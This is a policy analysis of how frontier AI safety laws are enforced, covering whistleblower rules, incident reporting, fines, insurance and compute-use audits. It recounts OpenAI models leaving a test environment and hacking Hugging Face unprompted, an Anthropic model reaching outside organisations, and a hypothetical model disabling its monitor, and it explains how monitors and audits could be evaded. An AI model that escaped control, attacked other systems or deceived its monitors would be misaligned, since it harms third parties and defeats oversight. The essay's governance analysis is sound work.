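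A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The report may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53. Before anyone is hurt, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger, and any employee can report a misleading safety statement. The San Francisco Public Press was therefore too pessimistic when it wrote that SB 53 protects staff only after harm has occurred.

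The definition of danger is usefully broader than the rest of the statute. Once a company has trained a model above the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, covered employees can report catastrophic dangers from any of its foundation models, including those below the threshold, which need no risk summary.

The critics' other complaints are stronger. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. Developers often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses, so the law doesn't protect some of the people most likely to find a danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, notes that if an employee foresees 49 deaths, the danger falls below the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. It also notes that the law doesn't expressly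 protect employees who go public, even in an emergency.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, more might misuse the protection, and that developers' concern for their trade secrets was serious. But the protected reports go to officials and managers, not competitors. The state's public records law also exempts the reports from disclosure, so trade secrets are a weak reason to exclude a contractor who already knows them.

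An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This rule favors employees, but the state's fine for retaliation is a weak deterrent, because a developer with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in the $10,000 maximum in about ten minutes.

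### Anonymous channels

From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. According to MoFo, developers must update the employee monthly and send officers and directors a quarterly report unless the complaint is about them. California's SB 53 already requires the same channel and updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois channel as going beyond California's law.

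The updates make it harder for a company to quietly ignore a complaint. If nothing has happened after three months, the employee knows and can go to the attorney general. The anonymity is less dependable. When only six people saw a test result, a report that describes it narrows the search to those six, and LawAI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify the author. An employee can use California's channel in "good faith", but the protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause" to believe the report. Someone with an honest but poorly supported suspicion may therefore use the channel and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

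### Which employee could report what

New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions, so staff there depend on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees and contractors who report violations or dangers to public health or safety. Since 2025, Illinois's general law has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger in good faith. The state's new AI act also bans retaliation for reporting violations of the act, according to BillTrack50.

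The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive deals with gaming most directly, because it protects people who report conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the EU rules it covers, as well as conduct that is unlawful. Those rules have included the AI Act since August 2026. Protection extends to contractors, job applicants and shareholders, and to relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. People may report straight to the authorities and, in some circumstances, to the public. The directive may offer little help to an engineer whose contract and workplace are in San Francisco.

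No US federal law appears to have been written specifically for AI staff who report safety dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to create one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. Existing federal protections mainly cover other subjects, such as fraud against investors. They might protect an engineer who reports that a publicly traded developer lied to shareholders about its safeguards, but probably not one who reports only that the safeguards are weak.

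Ana, Ben and Chloe are invented people who each take good evidence to the authorities. Ana is an employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities, Ben is an employee who sells access to the models, and Chloe is a self-employed contractor who designs hacking tests. The table shows which of them each law would probably protect if it applied to their work.

| Law | The company illegally left a failed test out of its risk summary | An internal model could help to kill hundreds, but the company has broken no specific rule | The same, but with ten deaths |
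|---|---|---|---|
| California | Ana and Ben | Ana | Nobody |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben |
| New York | All three | All three | All three |
| EU | All three | All three, if the company's conduct defeats the purpose of the AI Act | The same condition, but harder to meet |
| US federal | Perhaps, if the omission misled investors | No specific protection | No specific protection |

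Chloe might count as an employee in California or Illinois if she worked full-time for one developer. Several leading developers are based in California, and employment law usually depends on where a person works, so California's regime, the narrowest of the three states', probably covers the most people.

### What companies must report

The three states define a *critical safety incident* in almost the same words. It means any of four events:

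- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

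| State | Ordinary deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

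When the reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, and in Illinois when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Suppose engineers find log entries on 1 March that strongly suggest a model disabled its monitor, and an internal inquiry confirms this on 1 April. The developer would have to report to Illinois by 4 March, but it could argue that it discovered the incident only on 1 April and had until 16 April to report in California. On that reading, a slow inquiry would postpone the duty to report. A rule based on reasonable belief produces more mistaken reports, but the developer can correct them later, as California explicitly allows.

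A developer could also game the exception for tests by describing most of its internal work as tests for deception, then arguing that it had meant to provoke any deception that occurred during that work.

### The OpenAI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to attack it. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

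The reason lies in the four definitions. The models did escape their developer's control, but the third definition also requires death or injury, and neither was reported. The first definition requires an injury too. An unsupervised cyberattack can count toward a catastrophic risk, but only on a scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth definition comes closest because it requires no harm. But it does require the models to have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and breaking out of a test environment through a technical weakness is not necessarily deception.

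As the state interprets the law, OpenAI did not have to tell officials anything about a model that had attacked another company, but it published an account anyway.

SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would probably have covered the incident. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, also commits signatories to report a serious cyberattack by a model within five days. But the code might not have applied, because the models were experimental and unreleased.

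Employees who wanted to tell the state about the escape would have faced the same gap. A covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the escape revealed a catastrophic danger. Other employees would have needed to believe that the company had broken a law, and laws against hacking usually apply only when a person acted with intent.

California could close the gap by making developers report whenever a model enters somebody else's systems without permission or gets past a security control, regardless of the damage. Developers would then have to report many small events, perhaps including the 80 or more losses of control alleged in the attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI. If a developer reported no such cases, its models might be safer, or it might not be checking for these events.

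### Why counting reports punishes honesty

The number of incidents a company reports is the number that occur, multiplied by the share it notices and the share of those it reports. Suppose developer A has 40 incidents and notices 90% of them, while developer B has 100 and notices 20%. If both report everything they notice, A files 36 reports and B files 20, so ranking them by reports would make B look safer even though it had more incidents.

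If customers or officials act on that ranking, A's easiest way to raise its rank is to monitor its models less. It would not have to hide anything, because a company has no duty to report an incident it has not discovered. This is an example of Campbell's law, and it also directly damages safety, because A would stop learning from the mistakes it no longer detects.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of incident reports, using only anonymous, combined figures. This prevents a misleading ranking of developers, but it also keeps customers from finding out which developer had a serious accident.

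### How aviation handles it

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong and gives a name and contact details. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then return the identifying part of the form to the person who sent it, remove identifying details from the report and add it to a public database.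 If the report reveals an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA and others who can fix it.

In return, the FAA will not fine or suspend the pilot if it later learns of the violation from another source, as long as the pilot filed the report within ten days, the violation was not deliberate and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still record the violation.

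NASA has received more than two million reports, but it warns users not to use that number to measure how often something happens. The aviation industry measures frequency through accident reports, which airlines must file separately, and through data recorded on ordinary flights, which many airlines analyse. This data can reveal a dangerously steep approach that no pilot reported.

An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could let engineers and contractors report near misses to a body without enforcement powers. The reports would be harder to anonymize than in aviation, because there are few frontier developers and a description of an unusual model could identify its maker. Immunity should cover honest mistakes by individuals, as it does in aviation, but not a developer that deliberately releases a model despite a failed test.

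### Making silence the worse choice

A simple comparison shows why confidentiality can do more than a moderate penalty. Let *r* be what a company loses by reporting an incident, *p* the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and *D* the total loss if it does, including the penalty for silence. Reporting is cheaper when

*r* < *p* × *D*.

Suppose bad publicity would cost a company $20 million and the penalty for silence is $1 million, so the company loses *D* = $21 million if its silence is exposed. If reports are public, reporting costs *r* = $20 million, and the company loses less by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above 95%. If reports are confidential and cost the company only $1 million in staff time and follow-up, a 5% chance of exposure is enough to make reporting the better choice. With public reports, the penalty would have to rise to $20 million to bring the required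 chance down to 50%.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires incident reports, but its penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't. Because the reports are confidential, a company could also file one and then change nothing. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company act.

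Outside evidence raises *p*. A company that suffers an intrusion has its own logs, cloud providers can see unusual traffic, and researchers find faults in released models. Members of the public can also report incidents to the California office, though the law requires the office to read only the reports from developers.

The office could use these outside reports to judge companies fairly. Suppose outsiders independently discover ten of developer A's incidents and ten of developer B's, and that A had already reported nine of its ten while B had reported two. A's 36 reports now look like candour, and B's 20 look like a small part of a larger problem. The office can even estimate the totals by dividing each company's number of reports by the share of the outsiders' incidents that it had reported:

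A: 36 / 0.9 = 40  B: 20 / 0.2 = 100.

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. With only ten outside cases, the estimates would be rough, and they would tend to be too low because both the company and outsiders are more likely to notice serious incidents than minor ones. The method works poorly for events that leave no trace outside the company, such as a model deceiving its monitor during internal research. For those, the office would need access to the developer's logs or a report from someone who was there.

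## Penalties and enforcement

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how large a penalty must be to deter a violation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. Let *g* be a company's net gain from a violation (the *S* − *E* of the inequality for gaming) and *F* a penalty that the state imposes with probability *p*. If the company keeps its gain either way, its average profit is

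(1 − *p*) × *g* + *p* × (*g* − *F*) = *g* − *pF*.

A penalty deters a violation only if its size multiplied by the chance of it being imposed is at least as large as the developer's gain from the violation. If releasing a model six weeks early earns a developer $20 million and the chance of a penalty is one in two, the penalty must be at least $40 million.

EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*). For a big developer, that is far more than any state law allows for a single violation, according to the caps listed by Latham & Watkins.

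| Law | Maximum fine | Largest gain it deters if *p* is one in two |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| New York and Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| EU, for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $300 million |

### What counts as one violation

To reach $40 million, California would have to prove 40 violations and Illinois 14 (one at $1 million and 13 at $3 million). How violations are counted can therefore matter more than the cap. California's SB 53 doesn't specify whether a safety framework that is missing for 100 days is one violation or 100. In Illinois, it is also unclear whether a "subsequent" violation has to come after a court has ruled on the first. If a developer released three models without a required assessment, its maximum penalty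 might be $3 million if a ruling has to come first and $7 million if it doesn't.

Some laws fine companies for each day a violation continues. A bill that US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September 2026 would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). At that rate, a fine would reach $40 million after 160 days. Daily fines give a company a reason to publish a missing document quickly. They work less well against a rushed safety test, because the test may be over in a week and few fines would build up.

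Courts can also count each misleading communication as a separate violation. California's unfair-competition law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but in 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, based on about 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. The attorney general used the same law in his November suit against OpenAI, and penalties under it could far exceed those under SB 53.

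No state appears to have brought a case under a frontier AI law itself by early December 2026, when only California's was in force.

### The EU's first inquiries

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores an order or refuses access to a model. It can also fine one that supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" (ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The word "incomplete" is useful against gaming because it covers an answer that is true but omits the worst test result.

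The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

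The first serious cases concern OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face and a similar escape that summer by an Anthropic model, which gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged both companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked for more information, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

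A fine is far from certain because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned whether the Act covers such failures. OpenAI's intrusion also happened before the Commission could impose fines, which gives the company another argument against one. A misleading reply to the October request would be easier to punish because the company would have sent it after the Commission gained that power.

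### Why more inspections may change little

The probability *p* combines several steps. Suppose a regulator inspects half of all companies each year, an inspection uncovers a violation 60% of the time, and the regulator penalises one in ten of the violations it uncovers. Then

*p* = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03,

and deterring a gain of $20 million takes a penalty of about $667 million. If the regulator inspects every company, the required penalty falls to $333 million. If it keeps the old inspection rate but penalises eight in ten violations, the figure falls to $83 million.

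*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment in Gujarat, in which the researchers worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. They also required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. The plants complied only slightly more often than before.

According to the researchers, the extra visits had little effect because they went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be the dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, the plants that the regulator was most likely to punish. The researchers used a statistical model fitted to the experiment to estimate that visits to plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as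 much as the same number of random visits. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment. The regulator still had poor information about pollution, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Assigning auditors at random is compatible with giving inspectors discretion over what to inspect. Random assignment stops a company from choosing a lenient auditor, while discretion lets inspectors use tips and past results to decide where to look. But discretion also lets a captured regulator avoid inspecting companies it favors. An AI regulator could choose most of its inspections and select the rest at random, which would also reveal problems that nobody had suspected. Because there are so few frontier developers, the regulator could visit all of them and would mainly have to choose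 which models, test records and staff to examine.

### Graduated enforcement

Companies that mean to comply may stop cooperating with a regulator that fines every mistake, but giving only advice encourages other companies to ignore it. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* addresses both problems with a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. It moves back down when the company reforms.

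For a developer that had published no risk tiers, the steps might be a private inquiry, a public warning with a two-week deadline, a daily fine, and then an order suspending the model. Most cases should end early, but only if the company believes that ignoring a warning will lead to the later steps.

US air-pollution enforcement offers evidence for escalating the treatment of repeat offenders. The Environmental Protection Agency treats them as high-priority violators, who face closer scrutiny and higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated that ending this escalation while keeping total fines the same would more than double the damage from pollution. The threat of higher fines later gives a plant a reason to fix its equipment now.

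The enforcement pyramid assumes that the regulator will get a second chance. A regulator can warn a polluting plant after its first offence, but an AI developer's first serious violation could be catastrophic. A company can also learn to cooperate just before each deadline and then break the rules again. Regulators can reduce both problems by starting higher up the pyramid for dangerous violations and by keeping a company's past violations on record after it reforms. The EU has most of the steps it needs. Illinois has a cruder version, with a higher maximum penalty for later violations, while SB 53 provides only for a fine.

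### Certification by executives

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, and the executive who ordered an early release may already have collected a bonus for it. Requiring executives to certify the company's reports personally puts part of the risk on them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company to certify its financial reports. Wilfully certifying a false report can bring a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

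Such prosecutions are difficult. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, and several testified against him. Scrushy said he had not known, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. (In a later civil case, a judge found him responsible and ordered him to pay $2.9 billion.)

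A penalty that depends on knowledge gives executives a reason not to ask. An AI law could instead require the chief executive to certify specific facts after making specified inquiries:

> I have read the full list of dangerous-capability tests run on this model. The published summary includes every result that exceeded a threshold in our framework. The heads of testing and security have confirmed this to me in writing.

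An executive who signed the statement without seeing the list could not use ignorance as a defence. But the statement would reveal little if the framework set no clear thresholds, and executives might shift the risk to junior staff by making them sign similar statements.

### Orders to withdraw a model

When a developer gains by releasing a model early, an order to suspend the model can take that gain away. It can also cost the developer far more than a fine. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would lose about $55 million of it for each day of a full suspension.

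US regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020, which cost the company about $20 billion. The criminal fine in its 2021 settlement was $243.6 million, roughly an eightieth as much.

Regulators are reluctant to order a product withdrawn when the losses would be large. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after most other countries had done so. Withdrawing a widely used AI model would disrupt hospitals, software companies and other customers that had done nothing wrong, and the developer would point this out to officials. Customers could prepare by keeping a second supplier, and the regulator could suspend one dangerous function instead of the whole model. A withdrawal order is of little use once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone may already have a copy. If a model is used only inside the company, officials would need access to the company's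 systems to check that it had stopped using the model.

### Civil liability

Under civil liability, victims sue and the company pays for the harm it caused, so regulators do not have to discover the harm or set a fine in advance. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) points out that private suits work well when victims know who injured them. If courts always made companies pay for the full harm, a company would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. When the chance of having to pay is only *p*, the payment has to rise to the harm divided by *p* to keep that incentive, a formula the paper traces to Jeremy Bentham in 1789.

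Medicine offers some evidence that liability can improve safety. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums of any doctors. Their professional society studied the claims against them and found that many severe injuries came from breathing problems that nobody had noticed in time. It adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and claims for such injuries later fell. Better monitors became available in the same years, so liability cannot explain the whole decline. Anaesthetists also had thousands of past claims to learn from, whereas AI developers have no such record for catastrophes.

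Liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only

0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million.

The company would therefore refuse to spend $60 million to remove the risk, although the public would benefit by almost $1 billion. Making liability unlimited by law doesn't change this. Japanese law set no limit on what a nuclear operator owed, but TEPCO could not cover the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the state took control of it the next year.

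Companies can also limit their liability by moving dangerous work into firms with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) found that small firms had multiplied in industries where workers faced slow-acting hazards such as carcinogens, which suggests that larger companies were doing this. An AI developer could similarly shield itself by putting its riskiest experiments in a subsidiary, unless the law made the parent company liable too.

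Victims of AI accidents may also struggle to prove which model caused the harm or what precaution the developer should have taken. They cannot sue under the Illinois act, so they would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product-liability law.

### Compulsory insurance

A law can require developers to insure against harm they might be unable to pay for. An insurer that charges careless companies more gives them a reason to improve before anyone is hurt, and it may inspect them to set the price. American workers' compensation works partly this way, since larger employers pay higher premiums when they have more injuries. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that workplace death rates would have been at least a fifth higher without workers' compensation.

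Insurers can price coverage for workplace injuries because they have records of many past injuries. They have no such record for AI catastrophes, and one faulty model could injure customers of many companies at once. An insurer might refuse to cover the largest losses or charge every developer the same price, which would not reward safety. A developer might also become less careful once an insurer covers its losses.

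The US nuclear insurance scheme is one model for covering larger losses. Each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more, every operator has to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. A similar pool for frontier developers would have only a few members, and an accident that ruined one might also reduce the others' revenue just as their payments came due. The US scheme also limits the industry's total liability, so beyond that limit victims depend on Congress for further compensation.

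### When harsh penalties encourage concealment

In theory, a state can save money by setting very high fines and inspecting rarely, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $200 million deters as much as a one-in-two chance of losing $40 million. Polinsky and Shavell derive this result in their simplest model but note that many scholars find it unrealistic. Harsh penalties may make offenders work harder to avoid detection and juries less willing to convict. Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment deters more than its severity.

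Concealment can defeat a fine that looks large enough. Take the developer that gains $20 million and faces a one in two chance of a $40 million fine. If it can spend $5 million on hiding the violation and cut the chance of detection to one in ten, its average profit is

$20 million − $5 million − 0.1 × $40 million = $11 million.

The fine would have to reach $150 million before hiding was no longer profitable, but every increase also gives companies a reason to spend more on better concealment.

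The state could set lower penalties for developers that report their own violations than for those that hide them. Suppose a violation earns a developer $20 million and the fine is $150 million. A developer that promptly reported the violation would give up the $20 million but pay no further fine, so it would have gained nothing by breaking the rule. One that hid the violation would face the $150 million fine. Lowering the fine for everyone would instead make open violations profitable. The state would have to calculate the gain correctly, and a developer would try to make it look small.

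The US Justice Department lets the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel escape criminal prosecution. In 1993, it made this leniency automatic for companies that came forward before an investigation began. Nathan Miller (2009) found that the number of cartels discovered rose soon after the change and then fell below its earlier level, which suggests that leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. Companies confessed partly because they feared that another member would do so first. An AI developer that breaks a safety rule alone has no such partner to fear, but its own engineers could report it if the law protected them well enough.

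## Searching a rule for loopholes before it takes effect

Fines can't deter a company that finds a legal way around a rule, so legislators should look for loopholes before companies do, just as software firms pay people to find security flaws before criminals do. Reviewers list every way a company could cheaply satisfy the draft's wording, then estimate what each would cost the company and how much it would gain. They add checks against the most profitable loopholes, search the amended draft again, and publish an estimate of how much gaming it would still allow.

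Researchers have already tried parts of this method. Pistillo and Villalobos examined four ways around compute thresholds, including growing a small trained model into a larger one, and proposed fixes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposal for a federal law and points out that the proposal's main duties, including audits and tests for severe risks, depend on prerequisites it does not state. For example, if an audit duty starts before an auditing standard exists, a company can satisfy the duty with almost any audit.

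### Reporting how companies use their computing power

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way for outsiders to check a company's promise to limit how it uses its computing power, such as a promise to use no more than 15% of it to make its models more capable. An earlier post from the AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*, argues that a well-run system based on risk assessments would be ideal, but that such assessments are subjective and so leave more room for official malice or incompetence than a measurable limit does.

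Under the proposal, the company first logs every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours and who ran the job. It then converts the hours to a common unit, estimates how much of its hardware is idle, and separates *capabilities research* from everything else. Work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research even if it also makes them safer. Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, an estimated error rate and descriptions of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power. An outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen illustrate what a company might publish with and without a limit:

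| Use of computing power | No limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The conversion to a common unit matters because chips differ in speed. Suppose a company serves customers with 100,000 old chips and does research on 100,000 new ones that are four times as fast. Research takes half of its computing power if measured in chip-hours, but 80% if measured by the work done. If the company claimed that the new chips were only twice as fast, it would report 67%. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

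### Hidden chips and misleading labels

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides attacks on a disclosure scheme into two classes. A company can mislead auditors about the computing power they can see, or use computing power they can't see. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about one attack from each class, misclassifying research and using computing power from outside the company, because both can happen without explicit deception. A team may sincerely regard its project as safety research, or may do research with a competitor's model through the same service that ordinary customers use.

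These two attacks differ greatly in cost. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). At that rate, a company that secretly rented an extra 5% of computing power for a year would spend about $890 million, and a financial auditor could find the invoices. Relabelling the same amount of work takes a few hours of staff time, so the labels need the most careful checks.

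The 30 random projects are one such check. If 10% of the computing power outside capabilities research is mislabelled, the probability that at least one of the 30 is a mislabelled project is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96.

But the company writes the descriptions, and if an auditor recognises only one in five disguised projects, the probability of catching one falls to 45%. An auditor who could read the code and interview the team would do better, but that again depends on access. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to explain in writing why an activity reduces risk without also increasing capability, and an auditor would check the explanation.

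Several checks could help find hidden computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates how much computing power five leading developers use. If a company's log added up to far less than the outside estimate, an auditor could ask why, though a rough estimate would not reveal a small discrepancy. A company might also split a job into parts that each look harmless, which is called *compute structuring*. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist derive a way to detect this using what cloud providers can realistically observe.

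An auditor could also measure the electricity that chips use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a chip drew while idle, answering requests and training. A monitor that had learned only the permitted patterns, idling and answering, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when the operator tried to disguise it in one of five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so auditors would need a way to combine the signals. If the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording the permitted patterns, the monitor may also treat later training as normal without raising an alarm. And the current does not show whether the training was meant to make a model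 safer or more capable.

### What the 6% estimate assumes

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic scheme is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%, but this is a forecast for a system that has not been tried. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" and published quickly because they consider the matter urgent.

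How much the error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If a company reports 15% and the error is 6% of that figure, the true share is at most 15.9%. If the error is six percentage points of all computing power, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% above the limit. To be sure the true share was no more than 15%, a regulator would have to set the reporting limit at 9%, and a company that reported honestly would lose two-fifths of the research the rule was meant to allow.

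Any such estimate also assumes that auditors have found nearly all the chips, that they agree on what counts as capabilities research, and that the reviewers thought of the main attacks. Companies with billions of dollars at stake will search for further attacks much longer than two researchers can. They would presumably also use the unmonitored 6% for their most valuable experiments, so its effect on progress could be disproportionately large.

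Anthropic has published a first set of figures on how it uses its research computing power, without an outside audit. It estimated that in one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of that computing power and research done by AI about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The figures leave out the computing power that serves customers. A small share is also easy to inflate. If Anthropic relabeled another 6% of its research computing power as safety work, the safety share would double, while the rest would fall only from 94% to 88%.

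The company's stock-market filing covers six months and is riskier to misstate, because investors can sue over false figures. According to Downing, the filing shows that most of the computing bill went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include their reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability.

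Reviewers should also consider whether a different rule would be easier to check. One alternative would bar companies from using models less than a certain number of months old for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge the limit on computing power to be about as good as this age rule or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Under the age rule, auditors would still need the log to check that no hidden chips were running a newer model.

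### Rewriting a rule on cyberattack tests

The same method works on a single sentence, such as "test every new model for dangerous cyber capability before release". The easiest way to game this rule is to run the test, find that the model is dangerous and release it anyway, because the rule attaches no consequence to the result. Four of its words are also easy to reinterpret.

If a rule covers only "new" models, a developer could avoid it by calling each version an update. Ten updates that each raise a model's score by three points would take it from 40 to 70 without any of them seeming like a new model. The developer could also raise the score without changing the model, by giving it better tools or more time to work. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large developers rather than particular models. A duty on the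 developer could apply to every model it runs, whatever the model's name or training compute.

If a rule requires a developer to "test" a model, the developer could comply with an afternoon of multiple-choice questions, or with one attempt at each task. A model that breaks into a system in 10% of attempts will usually fail on a single try, but an attacker who can try 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success. The developer might also test the model with its filters on, even though criminals look for ways around them.

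If the developer decides what counts as "dangerous", it can say that its model adds little to what competitors already offer. Five developers could each make that argument in turn, each releasing a model slightly more capable than the last. The word "release" also leaves out internal use and perhaps previews for selected customers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, before any release.

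A stricter version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

> 1. A large frontier developer may not let anyone use an AI system, inside or outside the company, until an assessor assigned by the state has tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The developer may use the system to prepare and run the tests, but only on a network with no outside connection.
> 2. A system is a model together with its tools, instructions and computing budget. A changed system needs a new full test unless the assessor finds, using comparable tasks, that its score has risen by no more than five percentage points since the last full test. Every system needs a full test at least every six months.
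> 3. The assessor removes the system's filters, gives it the tools and computing budget of the best-equipped user, and runs it 20 times on each of 60 tasks that the developer has not seen.
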